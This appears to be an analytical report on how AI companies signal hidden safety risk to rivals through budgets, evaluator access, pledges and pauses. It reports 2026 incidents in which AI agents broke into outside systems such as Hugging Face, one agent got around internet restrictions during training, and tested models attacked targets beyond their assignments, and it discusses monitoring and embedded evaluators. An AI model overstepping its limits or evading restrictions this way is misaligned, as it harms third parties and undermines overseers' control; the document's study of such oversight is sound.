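AI companies' files may come out sooner than DuPont's, which came out decades after the company made its choices. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For now, a rival has to rely on what the companies publish and what they let visitors see.

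### Money, staff and computing power

The public figures don't include a safety budget, which would be the simplest evidence. The research institute Epoch AI has divided spending at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing power for research and development, other computing power, staff, and everything else. Safety spending could fall under any of these categories. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about 9.7 billion dollars, but it could not separate out even the wages.

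Staff numbers are almost as scarce. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). In a questionnaire, it asked them roughly how many researchers and engineers worked in each technical safety team. Five companies returned the questionnaire, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research topics but did not say how many people worked on them.

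Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough outside estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, gives the count as about 373 out of more than 11,000 people, or 3.4 per cent, with some 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that nobody has defined a safety job. If another 373 engineers who train models to refuse dangerous requests also counted, the share would double without any change in the work being done.

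Company B would learn more from a series of accurate headcounts than from a single one. In the first example, B learned something because A hired a new team after its tests. A rival that sees one estimate a year, with a different definition each time, can't tell whether A's staffing changed when A learned something new.

Computing power may be the better measure, because AI research depends heavily on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research AI now performs, and how well it oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Anthropic compiled the figures itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

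Checking such figures would take a lot of record-keeping. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, including who ran it, on which model and for how many hours. Auditors would check the log, and the public would see the totals. In their invented example, research on more powerful models normally takes 66 per cent of a company's computing power, and 20 per cent during an agreed slowdown. They think their basic method would not withstand companies that wanted to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of the company's total computing power, auditors could easily confirm a drop from 66 to 20 per cent, but could not distinguish a company that devotes 3 per cent to safety from one that devotes 8 per cent.

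### What companies publish and whom they let in

Companies are more open about their tests. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes how the developer tested the model and what it found. Rivals can learn about the danger directly from a system card, unlike from a budget, but the developer decides what to include. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over how their documents present outside testers' findings. Results from before an OpenAI release are confidential unless OpenAI approves publication. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own account after OpenAI had reviewed it, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone.

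A reassuring test result is weaker evidence that the danger is small if the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to. OpenAI gave some testers a version of its model without this training. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters for its Gemini 3.1 Pro model but did not report testing a version without the training.

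OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after it had put the model into broad use inside the company. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model exceeds the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with governments in such a case. Neither statement mentions warning competitors.

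Much of the safety testing still takes place inside AI companies, Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Published research also gives only a partial view. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release, so a rival that counted papers would learn little about what went wrong afterwards.

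The newest measure is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessors have. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inside of models as they train.

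The fourth, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

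These terms are much better for B than another safety budget, because Apollo can publish what it finds about the danger itself. B might still receive only Apollo's conclusion, without the evidence, and would then have to trust Apollo's judgement. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

OpenAI's decision to give evaluators access is weaker evidence about the danger than their reports might be. The company linked the access agreements to an accord it had signed at the White House, and ITPro reports that OpenAI was under political pressure after the summer's incidents. A company under such pressure might let evaluators in whatever its private tests had shown.

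### Four ways to pay for a signal

CSET describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Patell and Guest use the same four kinds and credit the classification to the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of signal | When the company pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to pause at a set level of danger |
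| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Sales lost by delaying a finished model |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Wages and computing power for years of monitoring |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some of the money by its later conduct | Research that makes models easier to inspect |

The last example, from CSET, is research on inspecting models, which costs money now. The research makes each later inspection cheaper, so a developer that keeps inspecting its models recovers part of that money, while one that loses interest in safety recovers none of it.

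Real measures can change category, as when a promise becomes a sunk cost. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has promised 25 billion dollars for health research and what it calls AI resilience. The money becomes a sunk cost only as the foundation pays it out. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first billion within a year, but it didn't say how much would go to AI.

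CSET and Patell and Guest ask what a sender intends, but B wants to know what A has found, and the same signal can work differently for that purpose. For example, Patell and Guest's doubts about money already spent as a signal apply to a company only when it has a lot to gain from a false alarm.

A binding promise may even suggest that the danger is small. Suppose A promises not to release its next system if the system fails a danger test, and a failure would cost A $40 million in lost sales. If A knows the danger is large, it expects a 50% chance of failure, so the promise costs it $20 million on average. If A knows the danger is small, it expects a 5% chance, and the average cost is $2 million. If the promise would also bring in $5 million of new business from cautious customers, A gains by promising only when the danger is small, so B should read a binding promise as a sign of confidence.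 This reasoning fails if A would hold back a dangerous system anyway, because the promise would then cost it nothing extra.

### Companies that grow or change

Patell and Guest, who write about the United States rather than about companies, identify two problems that weaken such signals.

In the *power shift* problem, the sender's future power makes present costs look small. Suppose a company would forfeit 100 million dollars by breaking a safety promise but earn only 60 million, so it keeps the promise. If its market grows tenfold, it could earn 600 million, and the same penalty would no longer deter it. A deposit of the company's own shares would work better, because the shares would probably rise in value as the company grew. Patell and Guest consider deposits among the more promising signals, though governments have little experience with them.

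In the *type shift* problem, the sender's intentions change, either because new people take over or because the same people want different things once they have more power. Even a sincere promise can therefore tell adversaries little about what the state will do in ten years. Patell and Guest suggest that continued diplomacy could help by providing new evidence of intentions.

Both problems are milder for an ordinary company than for a dominant state, which might become too powerful for anyone to punish. Courts can still fine a company that has become rich. The problems also affect promises more than present spending. If A hires a safety team today because of a bad test result, B can learn about today's danger from the hiring, even if A dismisses the team next year.

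Patell and Guest also consider removing an option altogether, for instance by building AI systems that cannot help with certain attacks. This avoids the question of how large a penalty must be. But outsiders would struggle to verify that the option was gone, and developers can't yet reliably prevent misuse.

More hopefully, they point out that a signal need not convince a complete sceptic. In the first example, B buys its own programme once it believes the danger is large with a probability above about 82 per cent. If B starts at 50 per cent, it needs evidence that is at least 4.5 times as likely to appear when the danger is large as when it is small. If B starts at 75 per cent, evidence that is 1.5 times as likely is enough. A vague system card and a modest safety budget might therefore persuade a rival that is already worried.

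### Promises and delivery

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety spending in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he gave no figures.

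It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, partly because of its wording. The company had four years to deliver and was less than one year in. The 20 per cent also applied only to its 2023 stock of computing power. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of that stock would be only 1.25 per cent of the total four years later. But if Fortune's sources were right, a rival that had taken the announcement as proof of heavy spending would have been badly misled. The departures are also a small example of the type shift problem, since the people who had most wanted the promise kept had left and could no longer insist on it.

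In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, averaged only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of those companies may have had good security and sensible reasons not to describe it.

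The *AI Safety Index* is newer and covers more of what companies do. Its seven reviewers used 37 indicators and gave no company a grade above C+.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached danger thresholds. The institute is not neutral, and its chair, Max Tegmark, describes AI companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published pledge, so this finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do.

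When A withdraws a pledge, B can't tell why from the text of the pledge. By the earlier calculation, A may now expect to fail its own tests, which would suggest that the danger is greater. A may also have found that its rivals are closer than it thought, so that a pause would hurt its position more. Some companies do make their new pledges depend on what competitors do. This second explanation would give B a reason to speed up.

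### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety research also makes products better, so a company might pay for it without fearing a disaster. Tsoy's model of such spending covers everyday errors such as unqualified legal advice, and in it more safety training never makes a product less useful. The developer invests even though it suffers no direct harm when its AI misbehaves, because business customers pay more for a safer AI. A rival could learn about those customers from the developer's budget, but not about the risk of a catastrophe.

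This objection is right about gross spending, but a signal depends on the net cost. In the first example, A lost 8 million dollars by running its programme when the danger was small. If the programme also made A's product worth 5 million more, A would still lose 3 million, and B could still trust the signal. If it made the product worth 9 million more, A would run the programme whether the danger was large or small, and B would learn nothing. B therefore needs to estimate the programme's commercial benefit as well as its cost.

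B can also give more attention to measures that are hard to justify commercially. In a dispute that thezvi describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists several, including delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos, filtering biology questions so aggressively that the company loses business, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US Department of War. thezvi agrees that these measures were expensive.

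The safety measures are still open to interpretation. Amodei says that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each, and thezvi thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. Nathan Calvin, the critic in the dispute, has his own list, which includes 500 billion dollars in deals for computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. B sees both lists. Calvin's list makes the safety measures harder to interpret, but it doesn't prove they were insincere. A company that believed the danger was grave might race anyway, perhaps because it thought a less careful rival would otherwise win.

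Where the computing power comes from could help B estimate the net cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from its research on more powerful models. Customers lose services at once in the first case and get better products later in the second. In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the technology is less dangerous. Those figures depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works.

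Gan also finds that committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how well the research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities. If half of A's safety computing power also helps build its next model, the safety share overstates what A is giving up, and B may face a stronger competitor sooner.

### The intrusions of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 provided a rough test of whether visible safety effort had tracked hidden risk. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their AI agents had entered other people's computer systems without permission. The best-known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro also mentions an Australian government website.

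The *AI Safety Index* stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its reviewers graded the companies without knowing about any of this. The four companies that reported intrusions were the four with the highest grades. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, had the best grade for assessing risks.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how often its agents misbehave, how many agents it runs, how many incidents it notices and how many of those it admits. A careful company can therefore report more incidents than its rivals without being more dangerous.

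| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Intrusions per 10,000 runs | 1 | 4 |
| Actual intrusions | 10 | 20 |
| Share it notices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it reports | All | Half |
| Reported intrusions | 8 | 2 |

The careful company reports four times as many intrusions, even though its agents are a quarter as likely to commit one. The companies with low grades that reported no intrusions may have safer, less capable or fewer agents, or they may not be checking.

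Some accidents happen during testing. According to METR's investigation in August 2026, the Hugging Face attack took place while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's three breaches also happened during tests, which the company had set up wrongly. A company that never tests for dangerous hacking cannot have this kind of accident, but its customers might later discover that its agents have the same ability.

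Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to when incidents happened. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but it disclosed them only at the end of July, two weeks after the news about Hugging Face. ITPro says the first case set off a wave of admissions. Companies may have searched their old records, or found it easier to confess once a competitor had. Either could produce a cluster of announcements without a sudden increase in risk.

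OpenAI's case also shows that a company may not know the risk its rivals are trying to infer. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, made the break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, so for those few days Hugging Face knew more about the danger than OpenAI did.

A rival could have learned something from what OpenAI said before the attack. In its answers for the index, OpenAI warned that strong hacking skills could remove an obstacle to models escaping or sabotaging research inside a company, which was roughly the right kind of danger. It also described a system that monitored its standard internal coding agents. But as OpenAI described it, that system covered everyday coding work, and the attack came from a test.

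To learn from an incident, B has to know its cause as well as its size. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best explained by a faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals, though thezvi says it later walked the letter back. If the set-up caused the incidents, B only needs to check its own test environments. If the models were pursuing goals of their own, B's models may well do the same, because companies train their models in similar ways. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the first explanation, so B would want an outsider to confirm it.

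California's figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI isn't a risk rate either. It is an allegation in a lawsuit, and Anthropic or Google might have a similar number under the same definition. To compare companies, an evaluator would need one definition for all of them, the number of agent runs at each, and an estimate of how many incidents each had missed. The evaluator could make that estimate by staging harmless intrusions and counting how many the company's monitors caught. If they caught 40 of 50, they would probably miss about a fifth of real intrusions too, provided those were no harder to spot.

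## When one AI company acted first, who followed

A rival can respond to another company's safety measure by publishing a similar document, which takes a few people a few weeks. It can promise to take the same measure, which requires no action until it has to keep the promise. Or it can give up some sales, speed or secrecy. A rival that gives something up probably believes in the danger, but it may have found the danger in its own tests and learned nothing from the first company.

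### Two early delays

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of fluent text, but withheld the full version. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), warned that people might use the model to write fake news or spam. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

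The delay cost OpenAI little money, because it had no product to sell, but some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI also had little private information about the danger. It had described how the model worked, so anyone with enough computing power could build one and judge the risk. That August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

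Anthropic probably gave up more by delaying its first Claude model. The company trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. An earlier launch might have made Claude famous instead.

Few outsiders knew at the time that Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude, so rivals could not follow its example. Anthropic explained the decision in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), when it was already selling Claude. It had not wanted to speed up progress in AI, so a rival that knew of the delay would have learned what Anthropic thought about competition, but nothing about a newly discovered danger. Google instead responded to a competitor's product, announcing its own chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

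In October 2023, CSET published a case study of language model releases as costly signals. CSET praised Anthropic for delaying a release, and warned that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. By then the delay could improve Anthropic's reputation, but it was too late to serve as a warning.

### Safety policies that spread and then loosened

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI published a draft of a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar policies. Meta, Microsoft and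 Amazon had done so by February 2025.

Rivals clearly copied Anthropic's policy, but probably not because they learned anything from it about the size of the danger. The policy required little of Anthropic until a model reached one of the thresholds, and a company that thought the danger was small could have published the same text. Governments were also asking for such policies. Britain, for example, had asked leading AI companies to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023.

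Competition for staff may have helped too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who asks candidates who accept a job because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever they think it values, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. The mechanism would also spread any practice that candidates liked, whether or not it reduced a real danger.

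A company that copied another's safety policy could still loosen its strictest terms later. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

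Anthropic's reason was that no one would be safer if it stopped while less careful companies carried on. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without clear thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic's wider strategy also applies here. He points out that a company can set an example from second place, so it does not need to keep up to have influence.

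The new condition also makes a future pause harder for rivals to interpret, because they could take it as a sign of a comfortable lead and hurry to catch up.

### An offer to pause if others do

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its old promise with a conditional offer. An essay from its research institute, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), says Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay says a pause by one company would change the front-runner and achieve little else. Felstead agrees, and points to a 2023 open letter that asked all AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

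Like company A's promise to match B's spending, this offer requires nothing of Anthropic if nobody accepts. It shows that Anthropic would like the whole industry to have the option of slowing down, but a company that was ahead and wanted to stay there would like that too.

American competition law makes the offer hard to accept. Courts usually weigh the harm an agreement between competitors does against its benefits. But they treat some kinds as illegal whatever their benefits, including agreements to limit output, and Felstead thinks a court might see an agreed pause as one of these. Safety might not be an accepted defence, because the Supreme Court once rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competing on price would endanger the public.

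The legal risk depends on how much the companies commit to. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work on it and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models. Rivals would receive the private information directly instead of having to infer it from a budget. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but a contract with duties to notify, inspections and penalties helps prove an illegal agreement. So a company may lawfully follow a rival's example, but it may not be able to get the assurances that would make following safe for its business.

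### Precautions against biological weapons

Two companies took on similar safety costs within a few weeks of each other in 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter set of safeguards, including filters against requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and tighter security for the files that contain the model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out.

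Filters of this kind use computing power on every request and sometimes block harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a research version that added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. Both figures may have been higher or lower for the version that Anthropic put into service.

OpenAI did much the same eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the system as if it could. A rival could try both products and confirm that the filters existed, but could not see the test results that had led to them.

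OpenAI and Anthropic probably reached the same conclusion separately, despite the similar wording and the short gap. They were building similar systems and running similar tests, and in February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Anthropic's example may still have made it awkward for OpenAI to do less. Showing that OpenAI learned something from that example would require records of OpenAI running new tests, or interpreting old ones differently, in the weeks after 22 May.

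### Models that companies would not sell to everyone

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave selected companies and software maintainers access so they could fix their systems first, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic also gave up whatever it would have earned by selling the model to everyone.

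Altman called this "fear-based marketing". As a competitor, he had an obvious reason to play down the achievement, but he had a point about the incentives. A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is very capable, and large customers might pay well for early access. The net cost to Anthropic was therefore smaller than the lost sales, and Anthropic could even have made money overall.

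Rivals could check Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities against an outside test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated company network and reported that it was the first to complete a 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The test could not reveal Anthropic's motives, but it made them less important, because a company with a weak model could not have passed even if it wanted the same publicity.

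OpenAI later restricted its strongest hacking tools. In August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the most serious level of risk in its policy, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Google also restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model at the end of September.

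OpenAI therefore restricted Astra in much the same way that Anthropic had restricted Mythos, about five months after Altman had dismissed Anthropic's move as marketing. But OpenAI may not have changed its mind about Mythos. It had treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high hacking risk in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and it restricted Astra because of tests on Astra. An outside test again supported the warning. The Next Web reported in September that the AI Security Institute had tested Astra with its hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked a software supplier outside its assigned targets, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

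### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the kind of training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began to release Astra less than a week later.

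This pause slowed OpenAI's progress modestly. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software task that AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, losing two full weeks of progress would shorten the tasks a company's model could complete by about 8 per cent. OpenAI lost less, because it stopped only part of its work.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic may have started these measures before OpenAI announced anything. It had also disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July, so it had reason to stop regardless of what OpenAI did. Both companies bore costs, but each was dealing with its own accidents.

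Each pause was also partly for repairs, because OpenAI had to find out how its agents had escaped before it could restart training safely. Rivals could learn from the published investigations whether their own test environments had the same weakness, but they would have learned much less from the length of the pause.

OpenAI stopped a second time in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use that gave its most capable models access to tools until it was confident in new safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions.

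Shelving a nearly finished model should be more persuasive than a two-week pause, because OpenAI gave up sales while it was trying to raise money. But a rival could not tell from the decision alone whether only GPT-6.1 Astra had the fault. Releasing a model that ignored its limits might also have cost OpenAI more in lawsuits and lost customers than shelving it did.

No large rival is known to have stopped in response to OpenAI's decision. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing does not suggest that OpenAI's decision had alarmed Google. It also does not show that Google was taking advantage of OpenAI's trouble, because companies plan launches weeks ahead.

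### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His main reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because it now helped to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do. Rivals already knew about the attack, but Anthropic knew more than they did about how much its own models were speeding up its research.

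The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help on any legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step would also help with the second, because companies could trust an agreement more if evaluators already had the access to check it.

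Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. OpenAI cannot have examined new evidence in a few hours, so we can infer little from its response about what it learned from Anthropic. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so he seems to have reached his view earlier, probably because of his own company's accidents.

Others agreed without promising as much. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the whole plan. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* he added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Keeping them back would protect people from misuse of a released model, but not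 from a model that escaped during training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that the industry did not need to slow down. He also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A rival that counted endorsements would have wrongly concluded that Musk's company had given up more for safety than Meta, when Musk had only agreed in a sentence and Meta had already delayed a model.

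The essay was easy to read cynically because Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the documents it would need to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that the essay was marketing for that sale, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them. If he is right, an agreed slowdown might benefit both companies by protecting their lead over rivals. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who make a similar complaint about government intervention.

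These motives make the call for a joint slowdown weak evidence of danger. The promise of evaluators is stronger evidence, because Anthropic made it without waiting for others and the evaluators could expose the company's failings just before it sold shares.

### What became of the promised evaluators

Anthropic began to carry out its promise 33 days after the essay. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR's team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

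Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified. These terms apply only to METR. The biosecurity group SecureBio, at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

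OpenAI took 65 days to announce its programme. In October, before the announcement, it fired three employees who had worked on safety. According to a CNBC report, reprinted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

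Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. But if employees think they could be fired for talking to evaluators, evaluators will learn less than their contracts allow.

The work of the four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is real, but narrower in scope than Altman suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months under "scoped rules of access". Amodei had proposed that evaluators stay permanently.

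*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports criticism of the programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

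The assessors also differ in how far they serve the public. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

One of the assessors, Apollo Research, had already published its own standard, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on 30 September. It says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Evaluators' access and resources are already partly visible at Anthropic and OpenAI, but their influence will become visible only when one of them reports a problem that would be expensive to fix.

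OpenAI has therefore matched the promise in words and borne part of the cost. METR's position is the most useful part of the result for learning about a shared danger. It has a team inside Anthropic and will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training. If it found the same fault in both places, that would be good evidence that the fault was not peculiar to one company. Its separate confidentiality terms may limit what it can tell either company about the other.

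### The White House accord

OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and, as thezvi notes, did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI delivered independent assessments, which the accord asks for, but not the employee-like access that Altman had promised. By November, the White House may therefore have influenced the programme more than Anthropic's example did. Anthropic cited both its own commitment and the accord.

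Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by its board. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, which would give the companies a reason to sign whatever they thought about the danger. Zuckerberg signed two weeks after questioning the need for a slowdown.

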